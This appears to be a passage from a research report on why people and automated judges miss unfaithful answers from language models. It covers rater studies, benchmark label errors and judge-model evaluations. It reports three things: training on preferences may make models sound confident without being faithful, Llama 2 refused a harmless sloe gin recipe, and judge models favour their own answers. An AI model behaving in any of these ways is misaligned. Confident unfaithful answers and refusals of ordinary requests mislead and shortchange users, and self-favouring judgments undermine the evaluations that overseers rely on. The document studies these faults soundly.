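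The evidence for repetition is much stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. The standardised difference was 0.37 after a correction for small studies. Some of this could come from people remembering the statement and taking that as confirmation, but *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews experiments in which the effect also appeared for statements that participants did not recognise. It also describes an experiment in which people found aphorisms more convincing when they rhymed, an effect closer to that of good prose than the effect of coloured text is.

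These experiments support only part of the explanation for why people accept unfaithful answers, because the participants judged whether isolated statements were true and had no document to compare them with. A museum visitor who has the leaflet can look up what broke the lantern, so whether the visitor accepts an unfaithful answer depends on whether they bother to look.

People are not generally gullible. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles on how people rate the accuracy of news, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news (*d* = 1.12), and were better at recognising false items as false than true items as true. However, an answer that says "gale" where its source says "geese" is probably harder to detect than most false news, because nothing about it seems suspicious.

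### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how people judge text from language models. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four models and the rest by people. One group of online raters gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error.

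The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The request included the article to be summarised, so misrepresenting the request is close to being unfaithful to a source. We can't tell from the overall scores whether people noticed these errors and didn't mind, or never noticed them.

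Some raters also saw an answer written for a different request. They rightly marked it as irrelevant, but were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request. This resembles the halo effect in the DARPA translation tests.

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions about style. One was to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to sound cautious and uncertain. Others were to use simple or complex language. Raters checked 1,500 answers for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found an error. It includes refusals, but leaving them out barely changes the gaps between raters and researchers for factual errors.

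| Style requested | Factual error: raters | Factual error: researchers | Request misrepresented: raters | Request misrepresented: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The raters reported far fewer errors than the researchers did in every style of answer, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The researchers found about twice as many factual errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but the raters reported less than a third as many in assertive answers as in cautious ones.

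The researchers' figures are rough. A sample of 300 gives only about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 per cent is a handful of answers and could be chance. The researchers also knew what they expected to find. But neither problem can easily explain a gap as large as that between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent. The cautious answers had a lower error rate because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

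Complex language did not have the same effect. Raters reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. So the results don't support a general rule that any impressive style hides errors. They also provide little evidence about fluency itself, because the answers all read well and differed in how sure they sounded. Only about 1 per cent of the texts in the first experiment had mistakes in grammar or spelling.

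Lack of time probably explains many of the missed errors. Hosking and colleagues told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 per pair of answers, a median of more than £13 an hour. A typical rater therefore spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers. That leaves little time to look anything up, and a rater who doesn't look things up has to rely on how the answer sounds.

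### Training on what people prefer

Developers often use ratings like these to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score answers. The developer trains a second model to predict these judgments, then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer confident answers and overlook the errors in them, this training could make models more convincing without making them more faithful.

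People preferred confident answers. In the experiment with different styles, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Some of the correlation with assertiveness may arise because a good answer can seem more assertive.

The evidence that training increases assertiveness is much weaker. Hosking and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B, which was trained on preference scores by a different method. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. But Command was four times as large, the models had different training data, and both had learned from human preferences in some form. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest repeating the comparison with equivalent base models.

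In one printed example, Command and Llama 2 were asked how to make sloe gin, with no instruction about style. Command gave a recipe. Llama 2 warned that making it at home could be tricky and perhaps illegal, and suggested buying something else. RLHF can evidently also make a model too careful, depending on what the raters reward. Command's answers earned similar quality ratings while sounding less sure, so a developer can have answers that are both good and modest.

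### Do raters average?

A rater may also find an error and forgive it, or form a good impression of the whole text and stop checking. Benchmarks for summaries usually apply the all-or-nothing rule, but most provide only one human label per summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked in *Averaging Bias* whether those labels follow the rule.

Suppose a model summarises the lighthouse leaflet in three sentences: "Ann Doyle kept the lighthouse for nineteen years. The lamp went dark once in that time, in 1891. A gale broke the lantern glass." The leaflet supports the first two sentences but not the third. If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one 0, the minimum score is 0 and the mean is 0.67. Under the strict standard, which uses the minimum, the summary is unfaithful. The mean fits the impression that the summary is mostly right, and a rater who goes by that impression will label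 it faithful.

We can tell which rule a rater followed from many labels, but not from one. The table shows how a strict rater and a lenient one, who accepts any summary that is mostly right, would label four three-sentence summaries.

| Supported sentences | Minimum | Mean | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1.00 | faithful | faithful |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.67 | unfaithful | faithful |
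| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.33 | unfaithful | unfaithful |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.00 | unfaithful | unfaithful |

With equal numbers of each kind, the strict rater's labels correlate at 1.00 with the minimum and 0.77 with the mean. The lenient rater's labels correlate at 0.58 with the minimum and 0.89 with the mean. So if human labels follow the mean at least as closely as the minimum, the raters probably weren't applying the strict rule.

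The benchmarks had no human labels for individual sentences, so Zhang and colleagues had five freely downloadable judge models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, label each sentence. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence, the minimum drops from 1 to 0 but the mean drops only slightly, so an error-prone judge could make strict raters look lenient. Zhang and colleagues proved that the test still works if the judge's error rate stays below a threshold, which they calculated for each benchmark.

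The table gives the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, and the number of judges for which the mean did better.

| Benchmark | Texts | Average sentences | Minimum | Mean | Judges favouring the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

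Zhang and colleagues therefore report a uniform result on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval and a partial one on the other two. They add that a small gap doesn't rule out lenient raters. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the correlation for the mean was only 0.03 higher even when 60 per cent of the labels came from a lenient rule. In a simulation based on DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal when 40 per cent of the labels came from that kind of rule.

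The two benchmarks with the clearest results are the least suitable for this test. HaluEval labels 10,000 summaries published with news articles as faithful and 10,000 false summaries written by ChatGPT as unfaithful. Because these labels don't come from raters, they can't be used to study how people combine their impressions of several sentences. The mean may do better because some of the published summaries contain stray text, such as links to other stories, which makes the minimum 0 for a summary labelled faithful.

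AggreFact-Other consists largely of answers and claims, not summaries, and the program that split them into sentences often produced fragments. When Zhang and colleagues labelled a sample by hand, they set aside 54 per cent of the pieces as unclear or incomplete. Only about 4 per cent of the texts in that sample contained both supported and unsupported sentences, and these mixed texts are the only ones that can distinguish the minimum from the mean. The judge models classified 47 per cent of the texts as mixed, so many of the sentences they marked as unsupported were probably fragments.

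As a check, Zhang and colleagues also calculated the maximum, which accepts a text if even one sentence has support. Raters presumably don't follow that rule, but on AggreFact-Other the maximum matched the human labels better than the minimum for all five judges, and better than the mean for two of them. This too is what one would expect if the judges had raised too many false alarms.

The margin for judge error is also smaller than Zhang and colleagues claim. They state that every judge's error rate, including its 95 per cent confidence interval, fell below the threshold. The estimated rates did, but their detailed results show that on AggreFact-CNN all five intervals extend above it. For Qwen3-32B, the interval runs from 4 to 22 per cent, and the threshold is 17.5 per cent.

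Even with perfect judges, the test could not show whether raters forgave errors or missed them. Suppose a rater rejects any summary in which they notice an unsupported sentence, but overlooks each such sentence half the time. This rater will accept 50 per cent of summaries with one unsupported sentence, 25 per cent of those with two and 12.5 per cent of those with three. The labels will become less favourable as errors accumulate, much as they would if the rater were averaging over sentences. For some of the summaries in AggreFact-CNN, people marked the erroneous words, and the benchmark's makers then labelled any summary with a mark unfaithful. A false "faithful" label on one of these summaries must mean that the annotators missed the error or didn't consider it one.

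### Checking the labels by hand

The manual audit is easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues looked for texts labeled "faithful" although all five judges had objected to a sentence. They compared the disputed sentences with the source for up to 25 texts per benchmark.

| Benchmark | "Faithful" texts disputed by all five judges | Sentences reviewed | Confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 |
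| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 28 | 22 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 10 | 5 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 27 | 24 |

In one confirmed error, a summary puts Barcelona six points clear, but according to the article the manager is six games from winning the title. A reader could easily miss this, because the number six appears in both and both describe a football team doing well. Three of the four examples printed for DiverSumm are also confirmed errors, but they are stray lines such as "This report will be updated as events warrant", which a sensible rater might ignore.

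The researchers did the reviewing themselves. They couldn't see the models' verdicts, but they labelled only sentences that every judge had flagged, so they could work the verdicts out. The audit also covers only errors that all five judges agreed on, so it can't show how many others the raters missed. It does show that some texts labelled faithful contain plain errors. In AggreFact-CNN, where people assigned the labels and the sentences were mostly intact, the judges agreed on such an error in only about one accepted summary in fifty.

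Zhang and colleagues also ran the test on single sentences that people had labelled in two datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench. A language model split each sentence into about five atomic claims, and the same judges checked each claim. The mean of the claim scores matched the human labels better than the minimum did in all ten comparisons. Some of the sentences that people had accepted did contain errors, such as a resolution numbered 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, and a vote described as unanimous when the source says only that "the ayes have it". But when the researchers inspected ten disputed sentences from each dataset, they confirmed an error in only four from one and five from the other. With that many false alarms, the minimum would match the labels poorly even if the raters had been perfectly strict.

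Altogether, this is good evidence that people miss or tolerate small errors in text that is otherwise right. The evidence that they do so by averaging is suggestive at best. The cause hardly matters to someone using the benchmarks, because an automatic checker will lose marks for catching an error the raters missed.

### Would hedging or citations help?

Hosking and colleagues did not test warnings, but they did test cautiously worded answers, which similarly encourage readers to be careful. Raters reported more errors in these answers than in the assertive ones, although the researchers found fewer. Hedging therefore seems to make people more suspicious. The percentages don't show whether it also makes them more accurate, since suspicious raters might report errors in answers that have none.

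Hedging also has drawbacks. The cautious answers received the lowest quality ratings, and the instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent. If a model hedged every claim, readers could not tell which ones to check.

A citation can speed up checking only if the reader follows it. One of the errors that Zhang and colleagues confirmed was in an answer that credited a company called Saffron Edge with providing cloud services and cited "Passage ID 3". The supplied source was about Miami-Dade's own cloud system and never mentions the company, but the answer was labeled "faithful". A single case can't show how often this happens, but a citation can evidently make an unsupported answer look supported.

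Explanations can mislead in a similar way. Hosking and colleagues cite Si and others (2023), who found that people relied too much on a language model's explanations when they were convincing but wrong. They also cite Kabir and others (2023), who found that people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

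### When is it reasonable to trust a fluent answer?

Nobody can check everything, and a habit of believing what reads easily might serve people well overall. Reber and Unkelbach defend such a habit using Bayes' theorem. The probability that a statement is true, given that it feels easy to process, is

$$p(\text{true}\mid\text{fluent}) = \frac{p(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,p(\text{true})}{p(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,p(\text{true}) + p(\text{fluent}\mid\text{false})\,p(\text{false})}$$

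Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has encountered before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally easy to process. The formula then reduces to *p*(true), the share of those statements that are true. If more than half are true, a person who believes the fluent ones will be right more often than wrong. Reber and Unkelbach think most are true, because people usually try to say what is true and because a pyramid has only one true height but any number of false ones.

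However, under that assumption a fluent statement is just as likely to be true as any other statement the person has met. The argument therefore justifies believing most of what one hears, but not believing fluent statements more readily. It can likewise be reasonable to trust a language model's answers if errors are rare, but the quality of the writing is not a reason to trust them.

Whether to check then depends on the stakes. If a share *q* of answers is unfaithful, a check catches a share *d* of the errors, and acting on an error costs *L*, checking is worthwhile when

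$$q \, d \, L > c$$

where *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose that 5 per cent of answers are unfaithful and that a three-minute check catches 80 per cent of the errors. Checking then pays if an error would cost more than 75 minutes of work. Most people could reasonably skip it when settling a bet about a lighthouse, but not when summarising a patient's notes.

People have to estimate *q*, and they tend to do so from the errors they notice. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment found factual errors in 2.2 per cent of the assertive answers. At that rate, the same check would be worthwhile only if an error would waste nearly three hours. At the researchers' figure of 24.6 per cent, it would be worthwhile for any error that would waste more than about 15 minutes. Someone who relied on the raters' figure would therefore check far too seldom.

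People can learn not to trust ease of reading. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which participants first saw statements they knew to be true or false, and all the easy-to-read ones were false. Afterwards, they judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy ones. But they could learn this only because they knew which statements were false. A museum visitor who never compares the answer about the gale with the leaflet doesn't get that feedback.

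The effort of checking doesn't excuse raters, whose job is to check. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-motivated raters and combining several people's judgements more carefully. Asking raters to judge each sentence separately would also help, because good sentences could no longer make up for a bad one. This would take longer, though, and a rater with three minutes for two answers could still miss the error.

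## How well do automated judges detect unfaithful answers?

Because careful human checking is slow, most benchmarks rely on automatic detectors, which are judge models or classifiers such as Vectara's HHEM. Researchers still need to measure how often these detectors are wrong.

### Prompting a judge and counting its mistakes

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical prompt for a judge model. The prompt describes the model as an expert in detecting hallucinations, defines a hallucination as information that the article does not support, and supplies the article and a summary. The judge must return a reason and the shortest unsupported piece of the summary, or "none" if it finds nothing. A program then counts any reply other than "none" as a detection. For example, if a summary of the lighthouse leaflet gave a gale as the cause,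 a good judge would return "a gale" and explain that the leaflet gives geese as the cause.

To validate a judge, researchers run it on answers that people have already labelled and compare the verdicts. The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, but it is misleading when most answers are faithful. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful and a judge gives these verdicts:

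| | Judge flags it | Judge accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summary | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Faithful summary | 40 | 910 | 950 |

The judge is right about 940 of the 1,000 summaries, so its accuracy is 94 per cent. This is lower than the 95 per cent that a program would score by accepting every summary.

Precision and recall show the difference. Only 30 of the 70 summaries the judge flagged are unfaithful, so its precision is 43 per cent. It flagged 30 of the 50 unfaithful summaries, so its recall is 60 per cent. Its F1 score is 0.50 for the unfaithful summaries and 0.97 for the faithful ones. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.73, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The program that accepts everything has an F1 of zero for unfaithful summaries and a macro-F1 of only 0.49.

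Researchers also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the recall for the two classes. This judge scores 78 per cent, while the program that accepts everything scores 50 per cent, the same as random guessing.

### FaithBench

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench partly to test detectors, and they wanted annotators to focus on summaries that were hard to judge. They ran five detectors (HHEM, two classifiers from Google, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges) on summaries that ten models had written for Vectara's leaderboard. They then chose passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Removing unsuitable passages, such as those that included advertisements, left 750 summaries of 75 passages.

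Two or three annotators read each summary. They selected any words that seemed unfaithful, labelled them as unwanted, questionable or benign, and explained why. Their instructions warned them not to confuse "faithful" with "factual". Each summary received the worst label given to any part of it. For the test of detectors, only unwanted and questionable content counted as hallucination. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

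| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS, which has GPT-4o check claims separately | 62.3 | 57.1 |
| o1-mini as judge, simple prompt | 61.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge, simple prompt | 56.2 | 39.9 |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.3 | 40.3 |
| MiniCheck (DeBERTa version) | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge, told to reason step by step | 52.2 | 30.4 |
| AlignScore-large, a classifier | 52.0 | 36.8 |

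RAGAS had the best scores on both measures but was only 12 points above chance. Most detectors were too lenient. For nine of the 13, more than 70 per cent of the mistakes were accepting summaries with unwanted content. RAGAS also seems to have been better at detecting that a summary had a problem than at locating the problem, because its balanced accuracy on individual sentences was 50 per cent.

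Bao and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning may mislead judges. That may be true of the step-by-step prompt they used, which came from Google's FACTS benchmark. But Tamber and colleagues found that the best prompt depended on the dataset. A different step-by-step prompt gave GPT-4o worse results than another FACTS prompt on FaithBench, but slightly better results on average across four datasets.

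The way the summaries were selected makes these scores much lower than they would be in ordinary use. If five detectors split three to two over a summary, only two or three of them can be right, so their average accuracy on such summaries must be between 40 and 60 per cent, however accurate they are on others. Selection can't explain all of the difficulty, since AlignScore wasn't used to select the summaries and did just as badly.

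Tamber and colleagues compared detectors on FaithBench and three less selective collections. With their FACTS prompt, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent on AggreFact, 83 on summaries from RAGTruth and 76 on TofuEval, but only 66 on FaithBench. The higher figures are a better guide to everyday performance, though the AggreFact summaries came from older programs whose errors may be easier to spot. FaithBench is lenient in one respect, because summaries were less likely to be selected when all five detectors agreed about them, even if they had all missed an error.

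### Showing the judge other people's corrections

Tamber and colleagues, some of whom had worked on FaithBench, then tried helping the judge with annotated examples. Their method, FaithJudge, gives the judge nine other summaries of the same article, along with the annotators' marks, labels and references to the source, before it assesses the tenth.

One article described paraxylene as "a reportedly carcinogenic chemical" and said a factory had been "slated for Xiamen" until protests led the government to move the project. A summary by xAI's Grok 3 dropped "reportedly" and claimed that the plant had been relocated from Xiamen. Tamber and colleagues report that FaithJudge detected both changes, though neither would look suspicious to someone who hadn't read the article closely.

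With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge gave these verdicts on FaithBench summaries that the annotators had labelled either unwanted or consistent:

| Annotators' label | FaithJudge flags it | FaithJudge accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 |

The judge given annotated examples had a recall of 81 per cent for unwanted summaries and a precision of 92 per cent. Its balanced accuracy was 84.0 per cent, compared with 68.8 for the best method without annotated examples, and its macro-F1 was 82.1. These figures exclude the questionable and benign summaries, so they can't be compared with the 62.3 per cent that RAGAS scored. When Tamber and colleagues included those summaries and counted them all as hallucinated, the examples raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 65.2 to 77.6 per cent. The examples also improved results on RAGTruth by 4 to 10 points,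 depending on the task.

FaithJudge's precision is high partly because two thirds of the summaries in this set are unfaithful. If it made mistakes at the same rates on 1,000 summaries of which 50 were unfaithful, it would flag about 41 of the unfaithful ones and 126 of the faithful ones, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. It would probably raise fewer false alarms on easier summaries, but a user can't assume that 92 per cent of flags will be correct.

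FaithJudge works only if people have already annotated summaries of the same source, so developers can use it to test a new model on the old articles but not to check summaries of new documents. These annotated examples also show the judge how strict the annotators were. Because the same small group labelled all ten summaries of a passage, some of the improvement may come from predicting that group's opinions better. Tamber and colleagues also noticed some wrong labels in FaithBench, which a judge could learn from.

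An imperfect judge can still be useful for ranking models if its mistakes affect them all equally. FaithJudge ordered six of the 45 pairs among ten models differently from the annotators, compared with 16 for Vectara's older leaderboard. *Verify with Caution* (2025) reports that the best automatic evaluators reversed at least one pair of systems, and that one evaluator reversed as many as four of the 15 pairs among six systems. Small differences between models on a leaderboard can therefore come from the judge's errors.

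### Failures of fact, context and instruction

A judge that is good at comparing a summary with its source may be worse at checking whether an answer followed the user's instructions. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 9,852 items from six datasets, comparing OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with five "decision models", which choose between fixed verdicts and give a probability for each, without writing an explanation. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent for gpt-6-sol, two decision models (pplx and jev) and, in the last column, a cascade, in which a second decision model judges the items where the first one's verdict is least certain.

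| Failure | gpt-6-sol | pplx | jev | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 81.6 | 78.9 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Makes up facts | 82.0 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 84.6 |
| Departs from the supplied context | 82.7 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 84.6 |
| Contradicts itself | 77.1 | 73.3 | 69.0 | 73.3 |
| Breaks an instruction | 78.9 | 71.1 | 61.8 | 71.8 |

The decision models matched gpt-6-sol at detecting answers that were unfaithful to the supplied context, but were much worse at detecting answers that didn't follow instructions. This difference may partly reflect the data, since each type of failure was tested on only one dataset. Still, a judge that scores well at checking answers against a source may be poor at checking whether they follow instructions.

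Pplx and gpt-6-sol had nearly identical scores for context but made opposite mistakes. Pplx missed 31.5 per cent of the unfaithful answers and wrongly flagged 3.2 per cent of the faithful ones. Gpt-6-sol missed only 5.9 per cent but wrongly flagged 28.8 per cent. A hospital with staff to review every flag would probably prefer gpt-6-sol, while a developer who automatically deleted flagged answers would lose far fewer faithful ones with pplx.

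Checking the 2,675 context items cost about $11 with gpt-6-sol and 9 cents with pplx. The cascades did better than gpt-6-sol on facts and context for 1 to 3 per cent of its cost, though the lead on contradicted facts was small enough to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues used the test results to choose how many items to pass on, which inflates the cascades' scores, but choosing on separate items lowered the scores by at most about half a point.

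A cascade relies on the judge being less confident when it is wrong, and that was only moderately true. Gpt-6-sol was the worst in this respect. It reported at least 90 per cent confidence in 88 per cent of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69 per cent of its errors.

### Checklists and separate scores

Different judges can also give different scores to the same answer, which is a problem for a company that changes its judge. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) had four models answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each summary, then trained a small statistical model to predict people's scores from these answers. Average agreement between the judges rose from 0.84 to 0.96, where 1 means identical scores.

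This measure does not account for chance, so it has the same weakness as plain accuracy. The summaries came from SummEval, where all three experts gave about 82 per cent of summaries full marks for consistency with the source. A program that gave every summary full marks would agree with itself perfectly. Nguyen and Ghose acknowledge that agreement has to be read together with accuracy. In their test, which used one dataset, their complete method came closer to the human scores than either a single prompt or the share of "yes" answers.

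*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the large judge model with small models, called OmniScore, trained on about 539,000 examples that GPT-4.1 had scored. They may therefore have picked up GPT-4.1's biases. They give each answer separate scores from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness, informativeness and clarity. The best one scores 1,000 answers in about three seconds for 3 cents, and always gives the same answer the same score.

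Alam and colleagues define a plausible text partly as one that is consistent with its input. This makes separate scores less useful for answers like the one about the gale, which sounds likely but contradicts the leaflet, because it should lose marks on both scales. Their definition of faithfulness also treats leaving out crucial information as unfaithful. Human raters gave similar average scores, 4.42 for plausibility and 4.30 for faithfulness.

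On 8,617 answers that people had scored, the best OmniScore model was off by 0.78 points on average, compared with 0.92 for Gemini 3 Flash. Alam and colleagues take this as evidence that small models can score answers reliably. But the human scores averaged 4.33 out of 5, so a program that gave every answer a 5 would be off by 0.67. If each task counted equally, its average error would be 0.74, still lower than the best OmniScore model's. These errors don't show that OmniScore can tell a faithful answer from an unfaithful one.

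### Do judges favour their own answers?

Developers often use a model to judge a comparison that includes its own answers. If the model favors them, the comparison is unfair, but it could also give them high marks because they are better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separated bias from quality by using IFEval, where a program can check whether an answer meets each constraint.

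Twelve models answered IFEval's requests and then judged all the answers, including their own. The researchers measured how often each judge wrongly passed an answer on a constraint it had failed. They divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. If a judge passed 26 per cent of its own failures and 20 per cent of the unrelated models' failures, the ratio would be 1.3. The researchers repeated the test on LiveCodeBench, where programs test computer code, and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which they had to use the majority vote of five judges as the correct verdict.

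| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5 runs from 0.48 to 2.53. The evidence of bias is much stronger for code, although GPT-5's ratio of 20 may not reflect favouritism in the usual sense. A model that misunderstands a programming problem will write faulty code and may well accept it later because of the same misunderstanding, which would still make it a poor judge of its own work.

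On HealthBench, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, enough to reorder the leading models. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. On IFEval, a majority vote of several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The judges there also got 9 to 19 per cent of verdicts wrong on constraints that a program could have checked.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a more consistent bias in rankings of medical answers. Each of eight judges favoured its own model's answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when models judged selections instead of prose and weren't told who had made each one. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even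 when the label was false. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias is related to how well a judge can recognise its own output. Together, these findings suggest that familiar style is part of the cause. If so, hiding the author's name would help only partly, because a judge could still recognise its own style.

Judges do not favour their own answers in every test. When Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another with FaithJudge, Llama 4 Maverick ranked itself last and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second to o3-mini. Liu and colleagues also cite research from 2023 in which judges favoured longer answers. This is a serious fault in a judge of faithfulness, because longer answers have more room for error.

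### What agreement with human labels can show

All these scores depend on correct labels and on the judge and the labellers using the same definition of "hallucination". *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) examines what happens when their definitions differ. Many benchmarks compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. A strict test of faithfulness rejects any claim the reference doesn't support, whereas a test of factual correctness rejects only claims that contradict the reference or are false. Suppose the question is "What broke the lantern glass at Carrow Point?" and the reference answer is "geese".

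| Answer | Faithful to the reference | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Geese. | yes | yes |
| Geese, in 1891. | no | yes |
| Geese, in 1902. | no | no |
| A gale. | no | no |

Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness. Two annotators both labelled 300 of these and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then tested seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, with prompts based on factual correctness and on faithfulness. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the factual correctness prompt brought the verdicts closer to the human labels and reduced the share of errors that were false alarms. A judge that applied the faithfulness prompt perfectly would look unreliable on this benchmark because it would reject "Geese, in 1891". Valjakka and colleagues don't object to testing faithfulness where faithfulness is the aim, as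 in summarisation.

Labels can also be wrong by the annotators' own definition. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), individual annotators were only about 77 per cent accurate after two rounds of training, though accuracy rose to 89 per cent when two of them agreed. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that individual annotators missed many of the errors in medical texts. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a re-annotation of RAGTruth that changed 1,546 cases, including 676 in which the original annotators had marked no error. One answer, for instance, turned "100 people" (95 passengers and five crew) into "100 passengers and 5 crew".

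Labels from annotators who miss errors can make a worse judge look better. Suppose that 20 of 100 summaries are unfaithful and the annotators notice only 15. A perfect judge flags all 20, so it agrees with the labels 95 per cent of the time and seems to raise five false alarms. A judge that flags only the 15 the annotators noticed agrees 100 per cent of the time. The risk is greatest if judges and people overlook the same things, such as a small error in an otherwise correct summary.

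Atasoy and colleagues tried to correct the labels in two datasets by re-examining summaries on which Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and the original label did not all agree. When the two judges agreed with each other against the label, the reviewers sided with them in 15 of 21 cases in one dataset and 55 of 63 in the other. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the procedure favoured the judges. The reviewers were two of the researchers, used their own definitions of hallucination, and could see the judges' reasons before deciding. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the label was settled by a vote in which both judges' verdicts counted. The reviewers never checked cases where the judges and the label agreed, so any error shared by all three stayed in the data.

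If evaluators plant the errors themselves, they don't need annotators to notice them. An evaluator could make two copies of a faithful summary of the lighthouse leaflet, changing one to blame a gale and adding to the other the true detail that the lamp was burning again by midnight. A judge of faithfulness should accept the original and reject both copies, while a judge of factual correctness should reject only the copy that blames a gale. This would show which definition the judge applies, not just how often it agrees with people.

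The results still depend on which errors the evaluator plants. In one dataset that Liu and colleagues used, GPT-4o had inserted a single error into each faulty answer, and all six judges were 12 to 18 points better at detecting made-up facts than contradicted ones. In another, where people had marked errors that models made on their own, the judges were not consistently better at detecting either type.

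## Do fluency, obedience and fidelity to the source conflict?

Developers use automated judges to train models as well as test them, and a model that gets better at what a judge measures may get worse at something else. Researchers suspect that training a model to follow instructions makes it less careful with its sources, and that training it on sources makes it worse at following instructions. They also suspect that models that stay close to their sources write less well.

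### Training for one goal at a time

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether following instructions conflicts with fidelity to the source by training small models in two stages. They first trained Meta's LLaMA-7B to answer questions and write summaries from supplied texts, then trained it on about 257,000 open-ended requests. After the second stage, its instruction-following score, GPT-4's rating of its replies to such requests, rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness score for summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

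Training for faithfulness also made a model worse at following instructions. Vicuna-7B is a version of LLaMA-7B that other developers had already trained on chatbot conversations. When Wu and colleagues trained it on the tasks with supplied texts, its faithfulness score rose from 0.43 to 0.82, but its score for following instructions fell from 0.79 to 0.49.

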